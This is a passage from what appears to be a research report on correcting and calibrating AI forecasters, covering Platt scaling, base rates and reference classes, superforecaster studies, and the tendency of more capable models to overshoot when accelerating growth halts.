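Another option is to train the forecaster on its own record so that it needs less correction afterwards. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this with biological hypotheses, such as the claim that a particular drug makes a particular gene less active in one line of cancer cells. A model read up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. The correct answer came from a real experiment the model had not seen.

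Researchers trained an open model, Qwen3, to give accurate probabilities and called the result Ibis0. They rewarded two versions for low Brier scores: one reasons in writing before it answers, and the other states a probability immediately. They trained another version, which calculates the probability directly from the model's internal state, on a logarithmic score. The table compares untrained models with the version that answers immediately and the one that uses the internal state. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows the score each model would get if a correction made it perfectly calibrated in each field of biology without changing which forecasts it could tell apart.

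| Model | Brier score | Approximate score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3, untrained, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.20 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability | 0.193 | 0.19 |
| Ibis0, from its internal state | 0.177 | 0.17 |

The untrained models scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, although their forecasts contained useful information. Given one true and one false hypothesis at random, Claude Opus 5 would give the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time, but its probabilities were too low overall. Igoe and colleagues found that Platt scaling brought untrained models close to Ibis0 in calibration but could not improve their ranking of the hypotheses. Ibis0 itself had almost nothing to gain from recalibration.

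The low probabilities may have been a reasonable response to the wrong base rate. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were true, but the databases they drew on are not evenly split. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

A shift fitted to this test could make forecasts worse where the base rate is different. Suppose it correctly moves a forecast to 50% when half of all hypotheses are true. In a laboratory where only 5% are true, the odds should be 19 times lower, so the same evidence would justify a forecast of 5%. An analyst who knows both base rates can make that adjustment, but the fitted correction doesn't include it.

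The models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each change in a model's log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. Correct reactions would give a slope of 1. Untrained Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its reactions were about eight times too large. The Ibis0 version that states a probability immediately reached 0.89. Random variation between answers explains part of the apparent overreaction, but the version that uses the internal state has no such randomness, and its slope was still only 0.41, even though it had the best Brier score. A model's final probability can therefore be too low even when the model reacts too strongly to each new piece of evidence.

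### Corrections that use more than the forecast

Platt scaling makes the same correction to every 30% forecast from a system, whether the forecast was based on a bank's accounts or a rumour, but a trained calibrator could treat them differently. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a question and related questions, then produce a new probability. That probability is calculated from how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no", rather than from a number it writes.

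This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%. Training the same model without the reasoning lowered it by only 2.7%, even though the model still had the wording of every question and all the probabilities. The related questions mattered much less, since giving the model ten runs of the original question instead, with their reasoning, still lowered the score by 8.9%. This supports the argument for judging a forecast by its evidence rather than by how extreme it is, although the test did not evaluate extreme forecasts separately.

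The improvement over simple averaging is less certain. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 gained 6.6% without any training, and the difference between that and 9.3% could be chance. An untrained GPT-5.1 that read the same material as the trained model gained 5.8%. In Murphy's preliminary tests, a supervising model like the one in Bridgewater's system did worse than a plain average, so reading the reasoning doesn't always help.

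A calibrator that uses the model's internal state can use information that never appears in the written forecast. The Ibis0 version of this calibrator ranked hypotheses best. It could also make much finer distinctions than the models that write a probability, which used fewer than 100 different values. But its calibration error was about twice that of the version that writes a probability.

Igoe and colleagues also trained it on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. It kept between 26% and 70% of its performance, depending on the field. Its calibration carried over to the new field, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. In each field, half of the hypotheses were true, which may be why the calibration carried over so well.

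Disagreement with human forecasters is another useful input. Tiwari and colleagues start from an existing forecast, usually a market price or a crowd's average, and move it part of the way toward an AI forecast:

final forecast = existing forecast + *λ* × (AI forecast − existing forecast)

This is the general correction from the start of the report, applied to ordinary probabilities, with the existing forecast as the centre and *λ* in place of *k*. If a market puts an interest-rate cut at 70%, an AI says 55% and *λ* is 0.2, the final forecast is 67%. The best value is

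*λ* = average of (outcome − existing forecast) × (AI forecast − existing forecast) / average of (AI forecast − existing forecast)²

*λ* is positive if the market tends to be too high when the AI is below it and too low when the AI is above it. If the AI's disagreements with the market are unrelated to the market's errors, *λ* is zero, however confident the AI is.

They combine four language models, fitting separate weights for each source and then shrinking those weights toward a set fitted to all sources. After *n* resolved questions, a source's own weights count for *n*/(*n* + 50) of the total, so at 50 questions the two sets count equally. Shrinkage is useful here too, but it applies to the correction rather than to the forecast.

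After calibration, the best of the four models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Adding the models still improved those forecasts by 3.35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 4.9%. The AI forecasts changed the result more in markets with little trading and in smaller crowds. Showing the models the existing forecast first cut the possible gain from combining by about half, probably because they then had less to add. More flexible machine-learning methods were not detectably better than the simple weights.

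### Why the correction differs between systems

Researchers have tested only some of the possible explanations, and training has the best support. Igoe and colleagues measured the same model before and after rewarding it for good probabilities, and its average calibration error fell from about 0.3 to 0.03. Training a forecaster this way can remove the error that an earlier correction was meant to fix. Access to market prices also seems to matter, based on Murphy's preliminary results for Kimi K2.5.

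Averaging may explain why a slope of 1.73 helped one Bridgewater system but not the next. Alur and colleagues applied it to an average of ten runs, and averages tend to be too moderate. Yuan and colleagues applied it to single runs, where it magnified random errors. But the two tests also used different models, prompts and questions, and neither paper reports the slope's effect on both single runs and averages. Extremizing GPT-5.1's ten-run average would be an easy check.

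Alur and colleagues' own explanation is that models hedge, probably because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. The hedging is sometimes visible. In the swimming example, o3 wrote that it had cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Another of their examples is less convincing. Asked whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, o3 noted that it does so about 61% of the time and trimmed its forecast from 62% to 60%. The index rose, but a calibrated forecaster with little other information would also have said about 60%.

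The link to human ratings is a conjecture. Igoe and colleagues cite research in which training of this general kind left models overconfident, though about whether their answers to questions were correct. The instructions to GPT-5.1 don't explain the reversal either. They included a warning that its score would penalize overconfidence, which should have made the model hedge more and made extremizing more useful.

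The mix of questions is another untested possibility. Every system Murphy compared did about as well as chance at predicting whether share prices would rise. A forecaster who strays far from the base rate on such questions is usually reacting to noise, so the right slope for them is close to zero. Even with the same forecaster, a test with many of these questions will favour shrinkage, while one with many questions whose answers are nearly settled will favour extremizing.

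### Building a record for a new model

Fitting a correction to each system is difficult in practice because models change quickly. Questions can take months to resolve, and by then the operator may have switched to a new model with different errors.

One way around this is to have the new model forecast questions that have already resolved, as long as they opened after its training data ended and its searches return only older pages. Most of the tests described here worked this way. Later information can still get through, however. Murphy found signs of it in 1.5% of the search results that passed his filters. Each forecast draws on many results, so 14 of the 76 questions that used web search had at least one suspect page.

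When Alur and colleagues tried an open model from OpenAI in their system, it appeared to beat every other model they tested. They then found that 17% of its searches had returned leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions. Such leaks also distort the fitted correction. If a model's searches reveal the answer, its forecasts are confident and correct, so its record makes confident forecasts look more reliable than they are, and the fitted slope comes out too high. The operator would then extremize the model's forecasts when, without the leaks, they might have needed shrinking.

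## How superforecasters use base rates and which base rate to choose

When an AI system has no useful track record, its operator needs another way to choose the value toward which to shrink its predictions. The usual advice is to start from the base rate, because superforecasters do. Their record supports this advice less directly than people often assume, and it doesn't settle which base rate to use.

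### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters take the *outside view* when they ask how often similar events have happened, and the *inside view* when they reason from the details of the case. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a tournament question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored, while another pointed out that the last such launch had been in 2017.

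The method associated with superforecasters uses both views, starting with the base rate and then adjusting for the details of the case. Suppose North Korea had launched such a missile in 10% of past periods of this length. The forecaster would start at 10%, perhaps go up to 15% because talks with the United States were going badly, and then make further small changes as news came in. Joseph Matveyenko describes a similar routine in *Forecasting Best Practices*, from the research organisation RAND. Matveyenko, the most accurate forecaster in a recent RAND tournament, gets a base rate from historical data and then builds quantitative models.

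### Training trials and written explanations

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from the Good Judgment Project. Each year for four years, the project randomly assigned volunteers to a training course of less than an hour or to no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

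Random assignment makes it likely that the course caused the improvement, but besides base rates, the course covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models and avoiding common biases. In the first year, the project also tested a second course that taught people to question their assumptions, identify causes and imagine the best and worst cases. That course did not teach base rates, yet it improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the one that did.

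In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Using comparison classes, the course's name for reference classes, was the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy. The link may not be causal, because forecasters chose when to use them. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness and time spent thinking, and people with those advantages may also be more likely to look up base rates.

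Karvetski and colleagues considered the tick-boxes weak evidence because people often misreport how they reached a judgement. They trained a program to estimate from a forecaster's written explanation whether the forecaster had used a comparison class. The program's score correlated with accuracy at 0.18 among 485 people hired through an online job marketplace. In 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, the correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.15 for the tick-boxes in the one year that had them.

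A correlation of 0.32 means that use of comparison classes accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy. This may be an overestimate, because the program relies on words such as "year", "average" and "last", which also appear when someone is simply well informed. Weighing opposing arguments correlated with accuracy about as strongly, at 0.20 in the first group and 0.28 in the second.

The training also had little effect on the program's score. After adjusting for the longer explanations that trained people wrote, the training raised the estimated probability that an explanation used a comparison class by about two percentage points. That change seems too small to explain most of the improvement in accuracy, unless the program missed many of the base rates people used.

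The course did more than make people cautious. Mellers et al. found that it improved calibration and also resolution, which uniform shrinkage leaves unchanged.

### Small updates

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their forecasts on 481 questions. They measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question could not create a link between the two. People who made frequent, small updates were the most accurate. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time, whereas superforecasters made about five forecasts and changed theirs by 11 points.

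Atanasov and colleagues tested whether smaller reactions to news would have made forecasts more accurate by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller. The Brier scores of the final forecasts got worse, by as much as 4%. Making the updates 20 to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones.

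Forecasters who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were good, so they had less to correct. Those who updated often started no better than anyone else but improved more over time. Telling a forecaster, human or AI, to move in small steps would not by itself make the first forecast more accurate.

Training reduced the average update from 22 points to 19. Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the training's benefit to smaller updates, but this figure comes from a statistical model, because the project randomly assigned the training but not the size of updates. They suggest that people who start from a stable base rate may give less weight to each new detail.

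However, the forecasts moved more on average than they would have if people had updated correctly, which usually indicates overreaction. Random noise in the forecasts could explain both findings, because it adds movement even when people underreact to real news.

### Noise, bias and information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these possibilities with a model, which it introduces with a coin game. Forecasters give the probability that two flips of a fair coin both land heads, which has a base rate of 25%. A forecaster who sees the first flip says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Those forecasts vary because of *information*. A forecaster who sees an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first one also says 0% or 50%, but this variation is *noise* because it has no connection with the outcome. *Bias* is a consistent error in one direction,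 such as believing that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

The table shows the average Brier score for each forecaster, before and after halving the distance between the forecast and the base rate.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Score after shrinking halfway to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | Always 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Sees the first flip | 0% or 50% | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| Sees an unrelated flip | 0% or 50% | 0.250 | 0.203 |
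| Sees the first flip but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0% or 60% | 0.130 | 0.136 |

Shrinking helps the noisy forecaster and hurts the informed one, although both say 0% and 50% equally often.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the tournament, treating every question as being about a change from the status quo. In one comparison, using forecasts from 30 days before each of 140 questions was settled, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.19 and superforecasters had 0.08. By the model's estimate, about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information.

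By the model's estimate, about 20% of these changes happened. A forecaster who always said 20% would have scored 0.16, better than the untrained forecasters. The untrained forecasters' average probability of change, calculated from the published estimates, was about 37%, compared with 21% for the superforecasters. Most untrained forecasters would therefore have scored better by moving toward the base rate, if they had known it.

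The estimates also imply a value of *k*, on a scale similar to log-odds, of about 0.2 for a single untrained forecaster and 0.6 for a single superforecaster. Even a superforecaster's individual forecasts are therefore noisy enough to justify some shrinkage. The superforecasters' figure may be too low, because the analysis replaced forecasts of exactly 0% with 0.01%, and a few such forecasts that prove wrong can greatly inflate the noise estimate.

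This comparison does not isolate any one cause, because the project had selected the superforecasters for their accuracy, trained them and put them in teams. The randomized comparison of trained and untrained individuals better isolates the effect of training. In the model, nearly all of the improvement in that comparison came from less noise, which is surprising because the course was meant to correct biases such as neglecting base rates. Satopää and colleagues suggest that base rates steadied people's first guesses, but they warn that this explanation benefits from hindsight.

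### How superforecasters earn extreme probabilities

A forecaster can start from a base rate and still end up far from it. If a calibrated forecaster's probabilities always stayed within ten percentage points of a 20% base rate, the best possible Brier score would be 0.15. To match the superforecasters' 0.08, a calibrated forecaster's typical distance from that base rate would have to be about 28 points.

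In Atanasov and colleagues' study, forecasters who made small, frequent updates had much better Brier scores than those who made large, infrequent ones. Better resolution accounted for 85% of the difference, meaning that their forecasts better separated events that happened from those that didn't. The other 15% came from better calibration, which is the part a uniform correction could improve.

Superforecasters also made very low forecasts that were usually right. Of the events they put below 5% on average five days before the question closed, 1% happened. But in the last ten days, their average forecast was too low, falling below the true rate of change, and Satopää and colleagues suspect competition was the reason. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the Brier score by about 0.0025 whenever the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who wants to finish first may risk a rare large penalty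 for many of these small gains.

This is a reason to check superforecasters' most extreme probabilities near a deadline, but not to pull all of their forecasts toward the base rate. An AI system that copied only their caution would miss most of what makes them accurate.

### Base-rate prompts for language models

An operator can tell a language model to start from the base rate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this instruction and 36 other additions to a plain request for a probability. They asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 ForecastBench questions. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23.

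| Instruction added to the question | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13 points |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 | 15 points |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | 16 points |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | 14 points |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 14 points |
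| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 20 points |

The two base-rate instructions in the second and third rows gave the largest improvements of any wording, but neither was statistically significant in the main analysis. Both were significant in a simpler test that treated every answer as independent. That test overstates the evidence because four models answered the same questions. Asking for Bayesian reasoning was clearly harmful in both analyses.

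The base-rate instructions also moved these models' forecasts further from 50%, because the forecasts were already close to 50% and historical frequencies justified more extreme ones. Telling a system to use base rates can therefore have the opposite effect from telling it to be cautious.

A second study added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and combined several instructions in one prompt. No combination reliably helped. Telling the models to start from the base rate and reason step by step made no difference. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, made forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023.

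Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts supplied no data, so a model had to remember a base rate or make one up. Newer systems can look it up. In *Automated Oracle*, accelxr describes the bot that won Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025. It researched base rates separately from the details of the case and then combined the two. De Neufville argues that speed is AI's main advantage over people, because an AI system can find a historical frequency for almost every part of a forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues' results show that telling a model to use base rates is a poor substitute for giving it the data, but they are little guide to how systems that can look up base rates perform.

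### Three base rates for one bank

To look up a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, and any event belongs to many. Suppose a regulator has one-year records for 10,000 banks, of which 100 failed. Among the 1,000 banks whose lending had grown quickly, 40 failed. Among the 500 banks that had lent heavily on commercial property, 40 failed. A bank in both groups has a base rate of 1%, 4% or 8%, depending on which class the forecaster chooses.

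The choice of base rate affects how much shrinking changes the AI forecast of 30%. The last column shows the forecast after shrinking it halfway toward each base rate in log-odds.

| How the analyst gets the base rate | Base rate | The AI's 30% after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| All banks | 1% | 6% |
| Banks with fast-growing lending | 4% | 12% |
| Banks with heavy property lending | 8% | 16% |
| Average of the three | 4.3% | 12% |
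| Treat the two features as independent evidence | 26% | 28% |
| Banks with both features | 13% | 20% |

A supervisor who inspects every bank with a forecast above 10% would inspect this one after shrinking its forecast toward any of the base rates except the one for all banks.

Averaging the three base rates gives the wrong answer here. Fast growth and heavy property lending both raise the risk, so a bank with both should usually be in more danger than a typical bank with either, but an average can never be higher than the highest of the three rates. Averaging also gives a third of the weight to banks in general, most of which have neither problem.

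Modelling the differences works better, provided the analyst allows for overlap between them. Fast growth is about 4.1 times as common among failed banks as among survivors, and heavy property lending is about 8.6 times as common. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 1 to 99 by both ratios gives a 26% chance of failure. But banks often grow quickly by lending on property, so this partly counts the same evidence twice. If the records include 150 banks with both features, 20 of which failed, the failure rate for such banks is 13%.

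The records may not include that many banks. If only 15 had both features and two of them failed, the rate would still be 13%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The analyst could then shrink the base rate itself toward the 8% failure rate of the larger class of property lenders, for instance by adding 50 imaginary banks that failed at that rate. That makes six failures in 65 banks, or about 9%. The right number of imaginary banks depends on how much small groups like this one usually differ from the larger class.

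The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the *reference class problem* affects every interpretation of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. The bank has a 1% chance of failing given only that it is a bank and a 13% chance given its growth and its property loans. Both probabilities are correct because they are conditional on different facts. A supervisor wants the probability given everything known about the bank, but the more facts the description includes, the fewer past cases match it. Eventually none match, so there is no frequency to look up, and someone has to judge which differences between the bank and past cases matter.

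### The dispute over the outside view

People can disagree about which class of past events to use. In 2010, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained on the forum LessWrong that people were using the outside view, which predicts an event from the outcomes of similar past events, to end discussions. One person puts a prediction in a class of failed predictions and refuses to discuss its details, and the other can do the same with a different class. Yudkowsky accepted that the method works for predictions about repeated, very similar tasks, such as students' estimates of when they will finish an assignment. He objected to using it for unprecedented events, where the choice of class largely determines the conclusion.

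In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, proposed on the same forum that people stop using the term and name the specific method they were using instead. By then people applied the term not only to counting similar cases but also to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models and distrusting claims that sound strange. He argued that the evidence from forecasting research supports using reference classes, and that the other methods had gained undeserved credibility by sharing the name.

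Defenders of the outside view reply that the inside view has a worse record. Karvetski and colleagues think the outside view is more accurate over many questions, though they grant that a shrewd judgment about an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude reference class. The untrained forecasters' failure to match a constant forecast of 20% is good evidence for this reply. People who skip the base rate because their case feels special usually overestimate how unusual it is.

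But that evidence comes from questions where a reasonable reference class was fairly easy to find. It can't settle a dispute between two people who both use base rates but count different past cases. Such disputes arise over AI progress, which even top forecasters have underestimated. Knowledge of the particular case can still help when change is rare. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though countries seldom acquire them.

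Kokotajlo's proposal is useful for AI systems because it is easy to carry out. An operator can require the system to list the cases it counted, in how many of them the event occurred, and each adjustment it made afterwards. A reader who disagrees can then challenge a particular case instead of arguing about which view is better.

### Testing a reference class

Listing the cases in a reference class lets an operator check whether there are enough of them for a reliable base rate. If none of 60 similar banks failed, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, so using a base rate of zero would be a serious mistake. Cases that share a cause, such as banks that failed in the same crisis, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

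The rate should also be reasonably stable over time. Suppose the regulator's 10,000 records cover ten years with 1,000 banks in each, and 80 of the 100 failures happened in a single crisis year. The failure rate was 8% in the crisis year and about 0.2% in the other years, so the overall rate of 1% fits neither. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of a crisis next year should start at about 2.6%. Atanasov and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Jonathan Koehler for ignoring base rates that are ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. Splitting the class, as here, is often better than ignoring its base rate.

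Causal similarity is harder to check because it depends on why the past events happened. If most of the failures were runs by uninsured depositors and this bank's deposits are insured, the past failure rate is probably too high for it. The analyst can compare insured and uninsured banks within the class. If they failed at similar rates, insurance may not matter much and the class can stay as it is. If the class contains no insured banks, its failure rate can't show whether insurance matters, and the analyst has to adjust the rate using knowledge of how bank runs work.

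Finally, the forecaster should choose the class before knowing the answer, and preferably before seeing the forecast it will correct. With twenty plausible classes, someone who wants to keep or dismiss the AI's 30% can probably find one that supports doing so. To prevent this, an operator can have one run of the model choose the class from a bare description of the question, without access to the news, while another run studies the case. The same precaution applies to tests on past events, where an analyst who knows which banks failed can easily define a class that contains them. If the operator also records and dates each choice, they can score the base rates separately once the questions resolve and see whether the system is choosing its classes well.

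## Why more capable models overshoot when growth stops

The best direct evidence that AI forecasts of large changes need shrinking comes from quantities whose growth accelerates and then stops. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave language models the early part of such series, including epidemics and house prices, and asked for forecasts. The more capable models tended to do worse when they had to look far ahead. Such results are unusual enough that *Inverse Scaling* used a public contest with prizes to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and collected 11 datasets.

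### How the experiments worked

For each quantity, a model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall below the 10th percentile 10% of the time and below the 90th percentile 90% of the time. Merrill and colleagues used the CRPS, which counts errors at every possible threshold, to score all five percentiles together.

They then ranked the models by average score and by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model in every pair was more accurate, and −1 would mean that it was always less accurate. Most comparisons used between 26 and 30 models.

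| Series | How far ahead | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy games | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Strategy games | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Synthetic epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
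| Measles in US states | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

The games come from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. A model read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast six quantities for later turns. At the longest horizon, the correlation was negative for the four that often collapse: treasury, territory, population and number of cities. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score, which rarely falls for long. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own.

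Merrill and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with 50 synthetic epidemics. They generated each one from a standard disease model, with near-exponential growth followed by a public-health intervention that cut transmission. The language models saw the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers. In a control experiment where the numbers grew in a straight line before dropping, the more capable models did better, even when the drop was permanent. A sudden fall is therefore not enough to produce the pattern, which seems to require accelerating growth as well.

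The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation results can't show how often this happens, because Merrill and colleagues chose those cases knowing that the growth had broken. The measles data are more representative. They cover 1,339 state-seasons (one state in one season) from 1928 to 1962, including all those with enough data and a peak of at least 50 weekly cases. The models received the first 12 weeks of numbers from each rise. But every forecast still began before the peak, which a real forecaster could not have ensured.

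The long-range correlations for games and measles are also uncertain, with 95% intervals that only just exclude zero. Removing three Mistral models halves the measles correlation at 16 weeks, from −0.40 to −0.20. The games correlation holds up better, strengthening to −0.68 when only the most capable model from each model family is included.

### What happens at each percentile

The CRPS combines penalties for the individual percentiles of a forecast. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 times the distance to the outcome if the outcome is higher, and 0.1 times the distance if it is lower. In the games, for quantities that can collapse, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns. The correlation at the 10th percentile barely changed.

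More capable models detect the growth better and extrapolate it further. They raise the 90th percentile to keep up with it but leave the 10th about where weaker models put it, so their ranges are wider. This helps while the growth lasts, but once it stops, the 90th percentile can be far above the outcome.

Merrill and colleagues say that in measles the higher 90th percentiles tracked the real peaks better but lost accuracy on ordinary seasons, when few cases followed. At 16 weeks, though, the 90th percentiles for measles were generally too low. Averaged across models, only 21% of outcomes fell below them, when 90% should have. The more capable models came closer to 90%. Their worse average scores must therefore come largely from a minority of forecasts that overshot enormously. At least three models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had average errors above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400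 for some of the best.

For example, suppose ten seasons each end with 2,000 weekly cases. A weaker model always puts the 90th percentile at 1,000. A stronger model puts it at 2,100 nine times and at a million once.

| Forecast of the 90th percentile | Penalty in each of nine seasons | Penalty in the tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Stronger model | 10 | 99,800 | 9,989 |
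| Stronger model, halved | 855 | 49,800 | 5,750 |
| Stronger model, capped at 10,000 | 10 | 800 | 89 |

The stronger model is far better in nine seasons out of ten, but its average penalty is eleven times the weaker model's. Halving its numbers lowers the average penalty but ruins the nine good forecasts, and in a severe season it would weaken a justified warning. A cap removes the absurd forecast without changing the others.

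Treasury forecasts in the games had a different problem. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) cites an analysis in which about half of treasury outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile at the longest horizons. Treasuries lost more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games, so the forecasts needed a much lower bottom end, which lowering the top end would not have provided.

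### Why yes-or-no scores miss the problem

Merrill and colleagues also turned the five percentiles into probabilities that a quantity in the games would exceed its median outcome. More capable models were more accurate on the Brier score for these probabilities (a correlation of +0.50), but less accurate on the CRPS for the same forecasts (−0.51). For measles at 16 weeks, the Brier correlation was positive at all nine thresholds tested.

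This is because a Brier penalty can't exceed 1. If the question is whether cases will pass 3,000 and there turn out to be only 2,000, the Brier score penalizes a confident forecast of a million no more than a confident forecast of 10,000. The CRPS penalizes the forecast of a million about a hundred times as much.

This limits what we can conclude from the experiments about shrinking probabilities. A hospital that only needs to know whether cases will pass 3,000 would do better with the more capable models, and the experiments give no reason to pull those models' probabilities toward a base rate. But if the hospital orders beds in proportion to the forecast, it could waste a lot of money on a single forecast that is far too high.

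### Size and post-training in Llama

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: a base model and a post-trained model at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A base model is trained only to predict text, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant. Each version continued 100 synthetic epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times each. The table shows the median CRPS at 210 days.

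| Series and model size | Base model | After post-training | Series where post-training raised the error more than tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemics, 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Straight line, 70 billion | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Straight line, 405 billion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was much worse than either alone. Post-training hardly changed the smaller model's typical error but produced many extreme errors. In the larger model, the typical forecast was bad too. In forecasts 16 days ahead, post-training had not yet raised the error tenfold in any epidemic.

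Some of these forecasts were impossible. No simulated population exceeded a million, yet the larger assistant's average error was about 36 quadrillion daily infections, even after Merrill and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the results. An operator who knew the numbers were infections could have rejected such forecasts without any statistics.

The comparison can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta combines several kinds of training and has not released the versions in between. The effect sizes may also differ with ordinary forecasting prompts, since the models here continued a list of numbers instead of giving percentiles.

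### Telling the model what it is forecasting

Numbers alone don't identify a series as an epidemic, so a model given nothing else can't use the fact that epidemics end. When Merrill and colleagues gave models the country and start date of each COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. A sentence identifying the measles numbers as data on a communicable disease raised the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the city and the price index raised the housing correlation above zero.

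Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly what was happening to each economy. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty", but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. A general reminder that the trend might not continue had little effect on either the hyperinflation or the COVID-19 results.

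The COVID-19 improvement may come partly from memory. A model given a country and a date in 2020 might recall what happened next, which no model can do for a new epidemic. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) similarly found in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's forecasts of past US inflation were about as good as standard methods, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. The measles sentence is better evidence that context helps, because it gave no disease, place or year.

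Influenza forecasts did not get worse as models became more capable. The correlation between capability and performance was +0.14 for recent US seasons and +0.22 for explosive historical ones. Neither was reliably different from zero, and the historical test included only seven models. Merrill and colleagues attribute this result to milder growth. A rule that shrank every disease forecast would therefore be too broad.

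More capable models extrapolate too far on only some kinds of series. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) tested a language model on artificial series that differed in how much each value carries over to the next, and the model overreacted to recent values at all six levels tested. With similar series, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that three large models, including GPT-4, estimated the carry-over nearly correctly, while smaller models made errors like people's. Greater capability helped in that study, as it did with straight-line growth.

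### A follow-up with the opposite result

In a later paper with the same main title, *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, several of them newer. They replayed each Freeciv game 1,000 times from turn 60 to compare each forecast with the range of possible outcomes instead of a single one. More capable models forecast quantities better. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.59, and it stayed positive at every horizon up to 150 turns. In the earlier games, the correlation at 150 turns was already −0.36.

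The change in questions may explain part of the difference. The new set left out treasuries, which had shown the clearest decline, and added several running totals that can't fall, such as cities captured. The newer models may also be better. Lee and colleagues did not rerun the old questions on them, so it is unclear whether the overshooting has gone away.

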